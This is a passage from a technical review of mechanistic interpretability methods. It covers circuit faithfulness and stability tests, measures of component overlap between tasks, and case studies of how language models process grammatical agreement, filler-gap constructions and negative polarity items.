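Their strictest tests cover three properties. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the model's score after the circuit is ablated to be unrelated to the full model's score. Minimality requires that removing any edge of the circuit have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

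Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The circuits for names and for years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit, and about half from the years circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

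Failing the equivalence test isn't always serious, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on 70% of prompts would fail even though its faithfulness was nearly perfect. Passing can also be misleading, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a departure from the ideal, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

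They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These circuits therefore contain much of what the model uses for each task, although they include unnecessary edges and miss some of the relevant information.

### Sampling error and non-uniqueness

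A circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and another sample might give a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with the bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such data sets for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

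Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The estimates from plain edge attribution patching varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the scores then produce different circuits, because the method keeps only the top edges.

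Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings, and in one case the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.071. But these circuits were tiny and not very faithful. For the names task in the instruction-trained Llama model, they had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reach 85% faithfulness, which usually have many more edges.

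Better scoring can reduce the variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change within each step by the gradient for that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and rises to 2 during the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, but the step-by-step score is 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, the activation's full contribution to the change in output. On four models and three tasks, the step-by-step method gave circuits that were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, and at least as stable when the prompts were resampled.

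More data and better scores won't help if the model uses different mechanisms for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This seems too strong, because an unlimited number of templates could still share a few mechanisms, and the templates in this experiment formed only two groups.

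Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, with a Jaccard index of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. The two results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts and compared circuits averaged over whole data sets rather than circuits for single prompts.

There may also be no unique circuit. If two heads are redundant, a circuit containing either one is sufficient, and which circuit is correct can't be determined by collecting more data. Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-uniqueness but don't prove it. A researcher can learn more by adding prompts and checking whether the circuits converge. If they don't, and the competing circuits are equally faithful, it is safer to report the parts they share than any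 one circuit.

### A checklist for published localisations

1. What differs between the two sets of inputs, apart from the function in the title?
2. Did the researchers test the set on new sentences, including some from templates that the search did not use?
3. How stable is the set? Look for both reuse across single examples and overlap between resampled data sets. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a minimum.
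4. Does the random control match the set in size, type and typical magnitude, and are there enough parts outside the set to build one?
5. Does the result hold under more than one kind of ablation?
6. Did the researchers ablate parts in groups, or freeze later components, to detect compensation?
7. How faithful is the set when everything else is ablated, and how do random sets of the same size score? A mean of single-example ratios is unreliable.
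8. Does the study report the effect of every ablation on every function? If all the scores are close to chance, a small specificity gap means little.
9. Do the conclusions survive a smaller set, a larger set and a second search method?

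## Measuring what two functions share

Suppose a researcher has located the parts of a model that handle verb agreement ("the keys are") and the parts that handle agreement inside a noun phrase ("these keys"). They can check whether the model uses the same parts for both rules by comparing the two sets, or by using one rule's parts in an experiment on the other rule.

| Measure | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
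|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Counts the parts on both lists | Did the search select the same parts for both rules? |
| Cross-task ablation | Removes the verb parts and tests "these keys" | Does the noun-phrase rule need the verb parts? |
| Cross-task faithfulness | Keeps only the verb circuit and tests "these keys" | Are the verb parts enough for the noun-phrase rule? |

### Counting shared parts

Suppose set A has 20 parts, set B has 50, and 15 parts belong to both. The Jaccard index is 15/55, or 0.27. Recall is the share of one set that the other contains, so it depends on which set is being recalled. B's recall of A is 15/20, or 75%, while A's recall of B is 15/50, or 30%.

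When the sets are the same size, the two recalls are equal, and their common value is the shared fraction $f$. The earlier conversion to the Jaccard index also works in reverse:

$$J = \frac{f}{2-f}, \qquad f = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

A shared fraction of 23% is therefore a Jaccard index of 0.23/1.77, or about 0.13.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues report shared fractions, which average up to 23% between different kinds of agreement. Han and colleagues report Jaccard indices, which average 12.9% between tasks in the same domain. These figures represent about the same overlap, because a Jaccard index of 12.9% corresponds to a shared fraction of 22.9%. The conversion is only approximate for averages. For example, if two pairs of sets have shared fractions of 0% and 46%, their Jaccard indices average 15%, but converting the average shared fraction of 23% gives 13%.

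### Chance levels and ceilings

Even sets chosen at random will share some members. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 units, so a top-1% set contains 768. Each unit in one random set has a 1% chance of being in the other, so the two sets share about 768 × 0.01 = 7.7 units, which is 1% of each set and 0.01% of the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report chance overlap as 0.01% of all units, but they give their other overlaps as percentages of the selected set, a scale on which chance is 1%.

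Smaller sets share a smaller fraction of their members by chance. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons, so two random sets of that size would share 0.1% of their members on average. A shared fraction of 23% is 23 times the chance level for top-1% sets but 230 times for top-0.1% sets.

The exact probability that random sets of sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$ share $k$ of a model's $N$ parts is

$$p(k) = \binom{n_B}{k}\binom{N-n_B}{n_A-k}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_A}.$$

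For the GPT-2 XL sets, this distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.7 units. Two sets with 20 units in common would be more than four standard deviations above chance even though 97% of their members differed, so even a small overlap can be statistically significant. Hanna and colleagues found that nearly all of their overlaps passed this test. But the test assumes that a search is equally likely to select any part, and every circuit they found included all the MLP blocks, so any two circuits shared them. A stricter test compares the overlap with that between functions that should be unrelated.

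Unequal sizes also limit the Jaccard index. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$J \le \frac{\text{size of the smaller set}}{\text{size of the larger set}}.$$

Hanna and colleagues found circuits that contained, on average, 0.71% of a model's edges for verb agreement and 3.00% for a task about coloured objects. Even if the larger of two circuits of those sizes contained all of the smaller one, their index would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. An index of 0.12 would mean that the larger circuit contained 56% of the smaller one, although it would look like slight overlap. Recall avoids this ceiling when it measures the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains, but it favours large circuits, which contain much of any small one. Researchers can also give all the circuits the same size, as Kisako and colleagues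 did in two of their three analyses, but the circuits may then reproduce different shares of the model's performance.

Sampling error lowers the overlap further. If two rules used exactly the same edges, but the search was as unstable as the one Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested, the circuits found for the two rules would probably have an index of about 0.56, not 1. A study should therefore report the overlap between repeated searches for the same function as well as the overlap between functions.

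### Testing one function with another's parts

The specificity test uses cross-task ablation. The researcher removes the parts that handle verb agreement and measures how well the model still chooses between "key" and "keys" after "these", then removes the parts that handle noun-phrase agreement and tests verb agreement. Han and colleagues did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of their 46 tasks (46 × 45).

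Counterfactual ablation can miss a part that both functions need, because it preserves whatever the part does the same way on the clean and corrupted prompts. Mean or zero ablation can reveal such a part.

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether the circuit for one task is enough to perform another. To test the verb circuit, the researcher runs the model on "She dropped these". Edges in the verb circuit carry their normal values, and all other edges carry their values from "She dropped this". Kisako and colleagues stress that only the list of edges transfers between tasks, not any activations from the verb sentences. The score is calculated with the same faithfulness formula as in the single-task test. If the full model's logit difference between "keys" and "key" is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −4.0 on the corrupted one, and the verb circuit gives 0.0, its cross-task faithfulness is 4/8, or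 0.5.

For circuits of fixed size, Kisako and colleagues divide this score by the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit. If that circuit scores 0.85, the verb circuit's relative score is 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. The relative score can be misleading when the target's own circuit has low faithfulness. For example, dividing 0.04 by 0.05 gives 0.8, although neither circuit can do the task.

Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it accounts for how much each part matters, whereas overlap counts a crucial edge and a trivial one equally. They considered weighting the overlap by each edge's estimated effect, but EAP-IG ranks edges better than it measures their effects. Faithfulness is also biased, because a circuit scores higher if it includes parts that help with the other task, and may score higher if it leaves out parts that work against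 the correct answer.

### How the measures can disagree

In the made-up model below, each number is the percentage of a function's performance that one part contributes. The contributions add up, and each circuit is the smallest set of parts whose contributions reach 85%. Many minor parts supply the remaining 15%.

| Part | Verb agreement | Noun-phrase agreement | Addition | Capital cities | Spelling |
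|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 5 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 each | 25 each | 25 each |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The two agreement circuits share one of their seven distinct parts, for a Jaccard index of 0.14. But that part accounts for most of the performance on both rules, so the verb circuit alone achieves 70% of the performance on noun-phrase agreement. A researcher who looked only at overlap would wrongly conclude that the rules are nearly independent.

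The circuits for addition and capital cities share three parts out of five, for an index of 0.60. Ablating the addition circuit lowers scores by 85 points on addition and by 75 points on both capital cities and spelling. The equal drop on spelling suggests that the overlap does not reflect a special connection between arithmetic and geography. Parts 8 to 10 may only read the question or prepare an answer, and a researcher who compared just two functions would not discover this.

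### Names and coloured objects

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for a circuit that serves two tasks with little obvious connection. They first showed that GPT-2 Medium uses much the same circuit as GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They then used path patching on the coloured-objects task, in which the prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on a table and the model has to name the pencil's colour.

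In both the names circuit and the colours circuit, some heads detect a repeated word (the second "pencil" in the colours task), and mover heads later copy the answer. Inhibition heads guide the mover heads in the names circuit. In the colours circuit, three "content gatherer" heads do this instead, by passing on information about which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the accuracy of guessing among three colours.

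Merullo and colleagues report that the names and colours circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Four of the others belong only to the names circuit and three only to the colours circuit, so 32 is the size of the union and 78% is a Jaccard index. The shared heads make up 86% of the names circuit and 89% of the colours circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

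For comparison, the paper gives overlaps of 22.2% and 16.7% between these circuits and one for completing a range of years. These figures are recalls, meaning the number of shared parts divided by the 18 parts of the years circuit. The Jaccard indices are about 0.10 and 0.07, so the contrast with 78% is larger than the recalls suggest. But half of the 18 parts are MLP blocks, which the other two circuits could not include because the researchers patched only attention heads to find those circuits. Counting only heads, four of the nine in the years circuit are also in the colours circuit.

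An intervention gives better evidence of reuse than the count does. On the colours task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, which doesn't help the model choose between them. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with one "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the researchers used their knowledge of which answers were wrong, and intervening on the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. But intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This suggests that the same interaction between heads works on both tasks.

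The shared heads were harder to find in larger models. The ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task included five shared heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover or negative mover heads on the colours task, although they were not in the top ten for that task. A model with more heads can have several that do the same job, so two functions may use the same kind of mechanism without using the same heads.

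### Editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) chose functions whose relations to each other are known in advance. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" returns the string twice and "reverse" turns it around. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. The other four join two strings or delete one of them. For each operation, the researchers learned a mask that selects individual coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs and fixes every other coordinate at its average value.

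Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. These circuits are large enough to overlap noticeably by chance. The smallest, for copy, keeps about 13% of the activations, and the largest keeps 39%. Two random circuits would have an index of 0.11 if each kept 20% of the activations, and 0.24 if each kept 39%. An index of 0.25 could therefore be strong evidence that two small circuits share parts, but almost no evidence that two large ones do.

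The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, with indices between 0.36 and 0.42, but they performed poorly on each other's tasks. The table gives the percentage of strings that each circuit edited correctly.

| Circuit | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Shift | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Even the 27% may overstate what the swap circuit can do, because swapping and reversing give the same result for strings of two or three symbols.

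A related problem is that scoring the whole output can make two functions seem to share more than they do. Mondorf and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. But copying and swapping differ only in the first and last symbols, and on those symbols the circuit scored 0.01 because it was still copying. A cross-task test should therefore score only the part of the output where the two functions require different answers.

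The copy circuit might also have failed for a reason unrelated to which parts it contains. When Mondorf and colleagues test it on swapping, they fix everything outside the circuit at its average value from copying. If some of those values encode that the task is to copy, they would push the model toward copying. Kisako and colleagues avoid this by taking the replacement values from the target task. The pattern among the six single-string operations also disappeared when Mondorf and colleagues used zero ablation, although the zero-ablated circuits were generally less faithful.

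Combining circuits gave mixed results. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but their union was correct on 78% of strings. Mondorf and colleagues take such gains as a sign of some modularity. But the union of the echo and reverse circuits was correct on only 6% of echo strings, compared with 93% for the echo circuit alone. This union contains every part of the echo circuit, so missing parts can't explain its failure. Everything outside the union was fixed at its average value from reversing, which may have pushed the model towards reversing the string.

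### Testing whether categories matter

With many functions, a researcher can ask whether those in the same category share more parts than those in different categories. Suppose there are three kinds of agreement and three kinds of arithmetic, and the average Jaccard index is 0.30 within categories and 0.10 across them. A permutation test shuffles the category labels among the six functions, recomputes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed 0.20.

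The overlaps are not independent, because an error in locating one function can change all of that function's overlaps. The researcher therefore shuffles the labels of whole functions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared overlaps within and across grammatical categories using a Welch t-test (p = 0.03), which assumes independent observations, so their p-value may be too small.

A permutation test needs enough functions. There are only ten ways to split six functions into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 even if the categories separate perfectly. With ten functions in two groups of five, there are 126 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 0.008. A low p-value doesn't establish why functions in the same category overlap, because their tasks may also have similar vocabulary or prompts.

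Clustering works in the other direction, by grouping the functions without using the labels. Agglomerative clustering starts with each function in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The researcher then compares the result with the categories using the adjusted Rand index. Let $S$ be the number of pairs of functions that are together in both groupings, $P$ the number together in the categories, $Q$ the number together in the clusters and $T$ the total number of pairs. The index is

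$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{PQ}{T}.$$

Here $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. If the clustering puts one of the three agreement rules with the arithmetic tasks, then $S = 4$, $P = 6$, $Q = 7$ and $T = 15$. This gives $E = 2.8$ and an index of 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but much of that agreement would occur by chance.

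Han and colleagues clustered their 46 tasks by neuron overlap. The clusters closely but imperfectly matched the four domains they had defined beforehand, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering always produces groups, and the researcher has to decide how many to keep. The groups can also reflect circuit size. Hanna and colleagues found that size largely determined recall, so tasks with large circuits may end up in one cluster regardless of what the circuits do. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting the same percentage of neurons for every task.

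## Worked case: the rules of grammar

A language model could have parts that serve grammar in general, separate parts for every rule, or parts that some rules share and others don't. Before transformers became standard, researchers studied a small version of this question in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells, or units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) zeroed the 1,300 units of a trained LSTM one at a time. Two units had a large effect on whether the model chose the right verb form. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects. Without it, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects, and without it,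 accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

At every word, a memory cell updates its content $C$ by the rule

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. Unit 776 can carry the number of "boys" past "car" only if its $f_t$ stays near 1 and its $i_t$ near 0 until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, whose activity rises between the subject and the verb and then drops sharply. Its connections push $f_t$ toward 1 and $i_t$ toward 0 in both number units. This is good evidence that the network used the structure of the sentence, because copying the number of the nearest noun would not require such a signal.

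Simple sentences did not depend on this circuit. Zeroing any single unit left accuracy on sentences like "the boy greets the guy" almost unchanged. Ten other units also encoded grammatical number, but each switched to the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing those ten together harmed accuracy on simple sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten. The LSTM therefore had two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement, and which one mattered depended on the words between the subject and the verb.

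### Sixty-seven phenomena in seven models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied all 67 of BLiMP's paradigms, which they call phenomena, in seven transformers. For each phenomenon, they ran the t-test localiser to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and took the top 1% of residual-stream units as the set for that phenomenon.

They first checked that the sets were stable by locating the units for each phenomenon twice, on separate halves of its sentences. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members, compared with 1.03% when the labels were shuffled. But both halves come from the same template, and the units might not respond to the same rule in sentences with a different structure.

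Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for the same number of random units. The loss ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 points in a Gemma model. If the average gives each model equal weight, the six models other than Gemma lost about 5.4 points on average.

In the DeepSeek model, the selected units distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but removing them barely affects the model's preference for the grammatical ones. Other units may carry the same information. In Gemma, the loss is so large that outlier units could account for part of it. Ablations that use average values instead of zeros make outliers a less likely explanation of the overall result. The causal claim is therefore supported on average across the seven models, but it is weak for at least one of them.

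### What different kinds of agreement share

Three of BLiMP's categories concern agreement: subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these keys"), and anaphor agreement, in which a reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers to ("Many girls insulted themselves"). The table gives the average overlaps and the number of units they would represent in a model the size of GPT-2 XL, where each set has 768 units.

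| Sets compared | Share of units in common | Units out of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| One phenomenon, two halves of the data | 63% to 95% | 484 to 730 |
| Two determiner-noun phenomena | 68.91% | 529 |
| Two subject-verb phenomena | 40.29% | 309 |
| Two anaphor phenomena | 23.10% | 177 |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% | 115 to 177 |
| Agreement and a change of noun or verb | 13.33% | 102 |
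| Agreement and other phenomena | 6% to 8% | 46 to 61 |
| Two random sets | 1% | 8 |

The main finding of Kryvosheieva and colleagues is that different kinds of agreement share two to four times as many units with each other as with the rest of grammar. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful functional category in these models.

Most units in each set are still not shared. Sampling noise can't explain this, because even the least stable sets kept 63% of their units from one half of the data to the other. If verb agreement and noun-phrase agreement used the same units, their overlap should have been near 63%, but it was 23%.

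The overlaps within the three categories are hard to compare with one another. BLiMP's eight determiner-noun phenomena are close variants of one pattern, with or without an adjective and with regular or irregular nouns, so an overlap of 69% is not very surprising. Anaphor agreement has only two phenomena, one for number ("themselves" or "herself") and one for gender ("himself" or "herself"). In the models, these two overlap no more than the closest pairs of different agreement types do, although a grammarian would probably call them one rule applied to two features.

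The control with substituted words raises a more serious difficulty. Its sentence pairs differ in one noun or verb, and both sentences are grammatical. The units that respond to this change overlap with the agreement units by 13.33%. That is more than the agreement units overlap with those for other grammatical phenomena, and nearly as much as the lower overlaps between different kinds of agreement. Agreement violations in BLiMP also come from changing a single word, so some of the shared units may respond to the changed word rather than to agreement.

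The percentages alone don't show how much of the sharing this explains. Suppose that two kinds of agreement share 115 units, and that one of them shares 102 units with the control. If all 102 are among the 115, only 13 units are left that could be specific to agreement, barely above the 8 expected by chance. If none are, all 115 could be specific to agreement. At the upper end of the range, at least 75 units are left, more than nine times the chance level. The higher overlaps are therefore decent evidence for a shared agreement component, but the lower ones add little. Counting the units that belong to all three sets would show how many are actually left.

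Grammatical number is another possible source of the overlap. In most of BLiMP's agreement pairs, the ungrammatical sentence mismatches singular and plural, so a unit could respond to number mismatches without responding to agreement in general. If the units for gender agreement overlapped with those for subject-verb agreement as much as the units for "themselves" do, number could not be the whole explanation.

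The evidence for sharing is also mostly correlational, because it comes from counting units that appear in two sets. Cross-task ablation would be a stricter test. If ablating the units for one kind of agreement also impaired another kind, but nothing else, that would show that the models use the shared units for both.

### The search for general grammar units

No unit appeared in all 67 sets, but this does not rule out units that serve grammar as a whole, because the requirement is extremely strict. Suppose a unit serves every rule and has an independent 95% chance of making the top 1% for each phenomenon. Its chance of making all 67 sets is $0.95^{67}$, or about 3%. At 90% per phenomenon, the chance is below one in a thousand. A model could easily contain several such units without any of them appearing in all 67 sets. Counting the units that appear in, say, at least 50 sets would be more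 informative.

Agreement also shares six to eight times as many units with unrelated phenomena as expected by chance, so some units respond to violations of very different rules. These units may process grammar in general, or they may just respond to unexpected words.

In the conference poster *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for general structure units. They built Chinese text with controlled phrases and sentences and picked out the units whose activity followed the rhythm of each. They then tested whether these units tracked how deeply a word is embedded in its sentence, after allowing for length. They selected 1,337 units in a Llama 2 model and 1,681 in a Llama 3 model, less than 0.4% of the total in each. Those percentages imply totals of roughly 340,000 and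 450,000, close to the number of MLP neurons in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, so the units are probably neurons.

Ablating these neurons lowered accuracy on a Chinese reading test toward chance, while ablating random neurons in the same layers made no significant difference. This is weak evidence for general grammar neurons, because a reading test requires far more than grammar. Accuracy would also fall if the model needed these neurons to process any text. Connecting them with grammar would require ablating them and testing the model on a range of grammatical rules, and on a task that requires equally careful reading but depends little on sentence structure.

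### Agreement across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their analysis in Russian and Chinese and again found that different kinds of agreement share units. The two languages are a useful pair because they handle agreement so differently. Russian verbs and adjectives change their endings to match nouns. Chinese verbs don't change with their subjects, so agreement in Chinese means something else, such as the match between a noun and its classifier.

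They then located the units for subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and found that languages with more similar syntax shared more of these units. But syntactic similarity is hard to separate from other kinds of similarity. Spanish and Italian have similar grammar, and they also have a common ancestor, much the same alphabet and many similar words, any of which could lead a model to use the same units for both.

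*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that family resemblance between languages is not the main reason for such sharing. This causal study patched attention heads in six models and 29 languages. In every language, the prompt consisted of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:", a pronoun and the beginning of the verb form, so the model only had to supply the last token. The researchers changed the pronoun, for instance from "I" to "she", and put one head's output from the original prompt into the run on the altered one. The head's score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes, with the gap measured by the logit difference between the competing endings.

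Each language thus has a map of scores, one for every head in the model. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and correlated the maps of different languages within each model. Among the 24 languages whose verbs agree with their subjects, the correlations were strongly positive in every model family, and not only between closely related languages. Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages also tended to divide their attention similarly between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt.

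Four of the languages, including Chinese, had no agreement in the forms tested. Their verbs had no competing endings, so for comparisons with these languages the researchers measured how much each head raised the logit of the correct token. The maps for these four languages resembled those for the other languages much less. English fell in between, and its third-person singular forms ("she walks") were closer to the languages with agreement than its unchanging forms were.

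Gidi and colleagues infer that the models use the shared heads when a verb has to change its form. That is plausible, but noise could produce the same pattern. In Chinese, changing the pronoun may have little effect on the verb. The scores would then be small, and random variation would make up more of the map, which lowers correlations whether or not the languages share a mechanism. The same objection applies to the unchanging forms in English. It doesn't apply to the similarity among the 24 languages with agreement. However, the prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, and the heads that complete them may not be the ones that handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

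*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a different intervention and also supports the case for sharing. The researchers located a rule in a subspace of the activations using one language, then intervened on that subspace in others. In four models and fifteen languages, the intervention carried over for subject-verb agreement, for the gender of pronouns, and for the movement of a phrase out of its usual place, which is unrelated to agreement.

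### Sentences with a gap

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", readers understand "who" as the object of "liked", although it comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler, and they call the empty place after "liked" the gap. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence has no filler, and "liked" needs an object such as "her". Questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared") all have a filler and a gap, and in many linguistic theories they share an underlying rule.

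In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether the Pythia models process seven filler-gap constructions in the same way. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the residual stream. Replacing an activation's component along that direction with its value from a sentence with a filler, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, should make the model predict a gap. They learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh.

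In single-clause sentences, transfer to the unseen construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either of two controls, at every position in the sentence. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, so the model had to choose between the same endings, a full stop or "him", for a reason unrelated to fillers. A direction that only made a full stop more likely would have worked on that control too.

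Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, which also changes "who" to "what". Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions. Directions learned on common constructions also tended to transfer better, but this tendency was less reliable. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough for a model to develop a robust mechanism, which it reuses for the rare ones. The pattern is tentative because there were only seven constructions, and two of them did not fit it. Topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") is rare but benefited little from the other constructions, and the relative clause is common but helped the others little. The proposed explanation, that these two are grammatically unlike the others, came after the results.

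A direction in the residual stream can't reveal which heads or blocks produced it, and two constructions might reach the same direction by different routes. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks on the same seven constructions. For a base sentence $b$ whose correct continuation is $y_b$, and a source sentence with continuation $y_s$, the score for one patched part is

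$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_s\mid b)}{p^*(y_b\mid b)}\right),$$

where $p^*$ is the probability after patching. Suppose that after "The man knows that the teacher liked", the model finds "her" eight times as likely as a full stop. If patching one head from the sentence with "who" makes the full stop twice as likely as "her", the head scores $\log(8 \times 2)$, or 2.8. A head that changes nothing scores zero.

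In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 heads had high scores at the verb across many constructions. These were heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, where 7.5 means head 5 in layer 7, counting from zero. The pattern of scores suggests that MLP blocks in the early layers first mark the filler, these heads then carry the information to the verb, and later blocks turn it into a prediction. The pattern was different in a control task with no gap, in which the model had to name the country of a capital city. The same heads had high scores on the artificial sentences and on twenty embedded questions from real text.

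The mechanism also developed at different speeds for different constructions. Embedded questions are about fifteen times as common as pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is you") in one collection of English text. In the residual stream, scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 training steps, while those for pseudo-clefts were still rising after 10,000. This is consistent with Boguraev and colleagues' suggestion that models first develop a mechanism for common constructions and later use it for rare ones, but it could also mean only that models learn rare constructions more slowly.

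### Negative polarity items

A second family of constructions, those with negative polarity items, gave a different result. These items are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or a conditional. A sentence can begin with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Since "some" could replace "any" in either case, comparing the probabilities of the two words would mix the effect of the rule with the model's general preference between them. Kumon and Yanaka instead compared the probability of "any" or "ever" in a suitable context with the same word's probability in an unsuitable one.

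Kumon and Yanaka found no common pattern across eight kinds of polarity context. Under negation, some of the important attention outputs came from earlier layers than in the other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives each had their own highest-scoring attention layers and MLP blocks. One linguistic theory explains all these contexts by a single logical property. An earlier study found signs of a mechanism based on that property in an LSTM, but these results don't support one for transformers. The polarity contexts all lead to the same one or two words, so the contrast with filler-gap sentences suggests that a common output isn't enough to produce a common mechanism. However, Kumon and Yanaka judged the similarity of the patterns without an overlap statistic, so it is hard to say how different the eight contexts are.

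To check that the three filler-gap heads do what the patching suggested, they multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed level, and it rose even for kinds of gap that the search had not used, such as a missing subject. It also rose noticeably for several other kinds of rule, including those for polarity items, quantifiers and which noun a pronoun can refer to. The gain on polarity items is compatible with the patching results, because the model could use these heads in all eight contexts while the other parts it uses differ between contexts.

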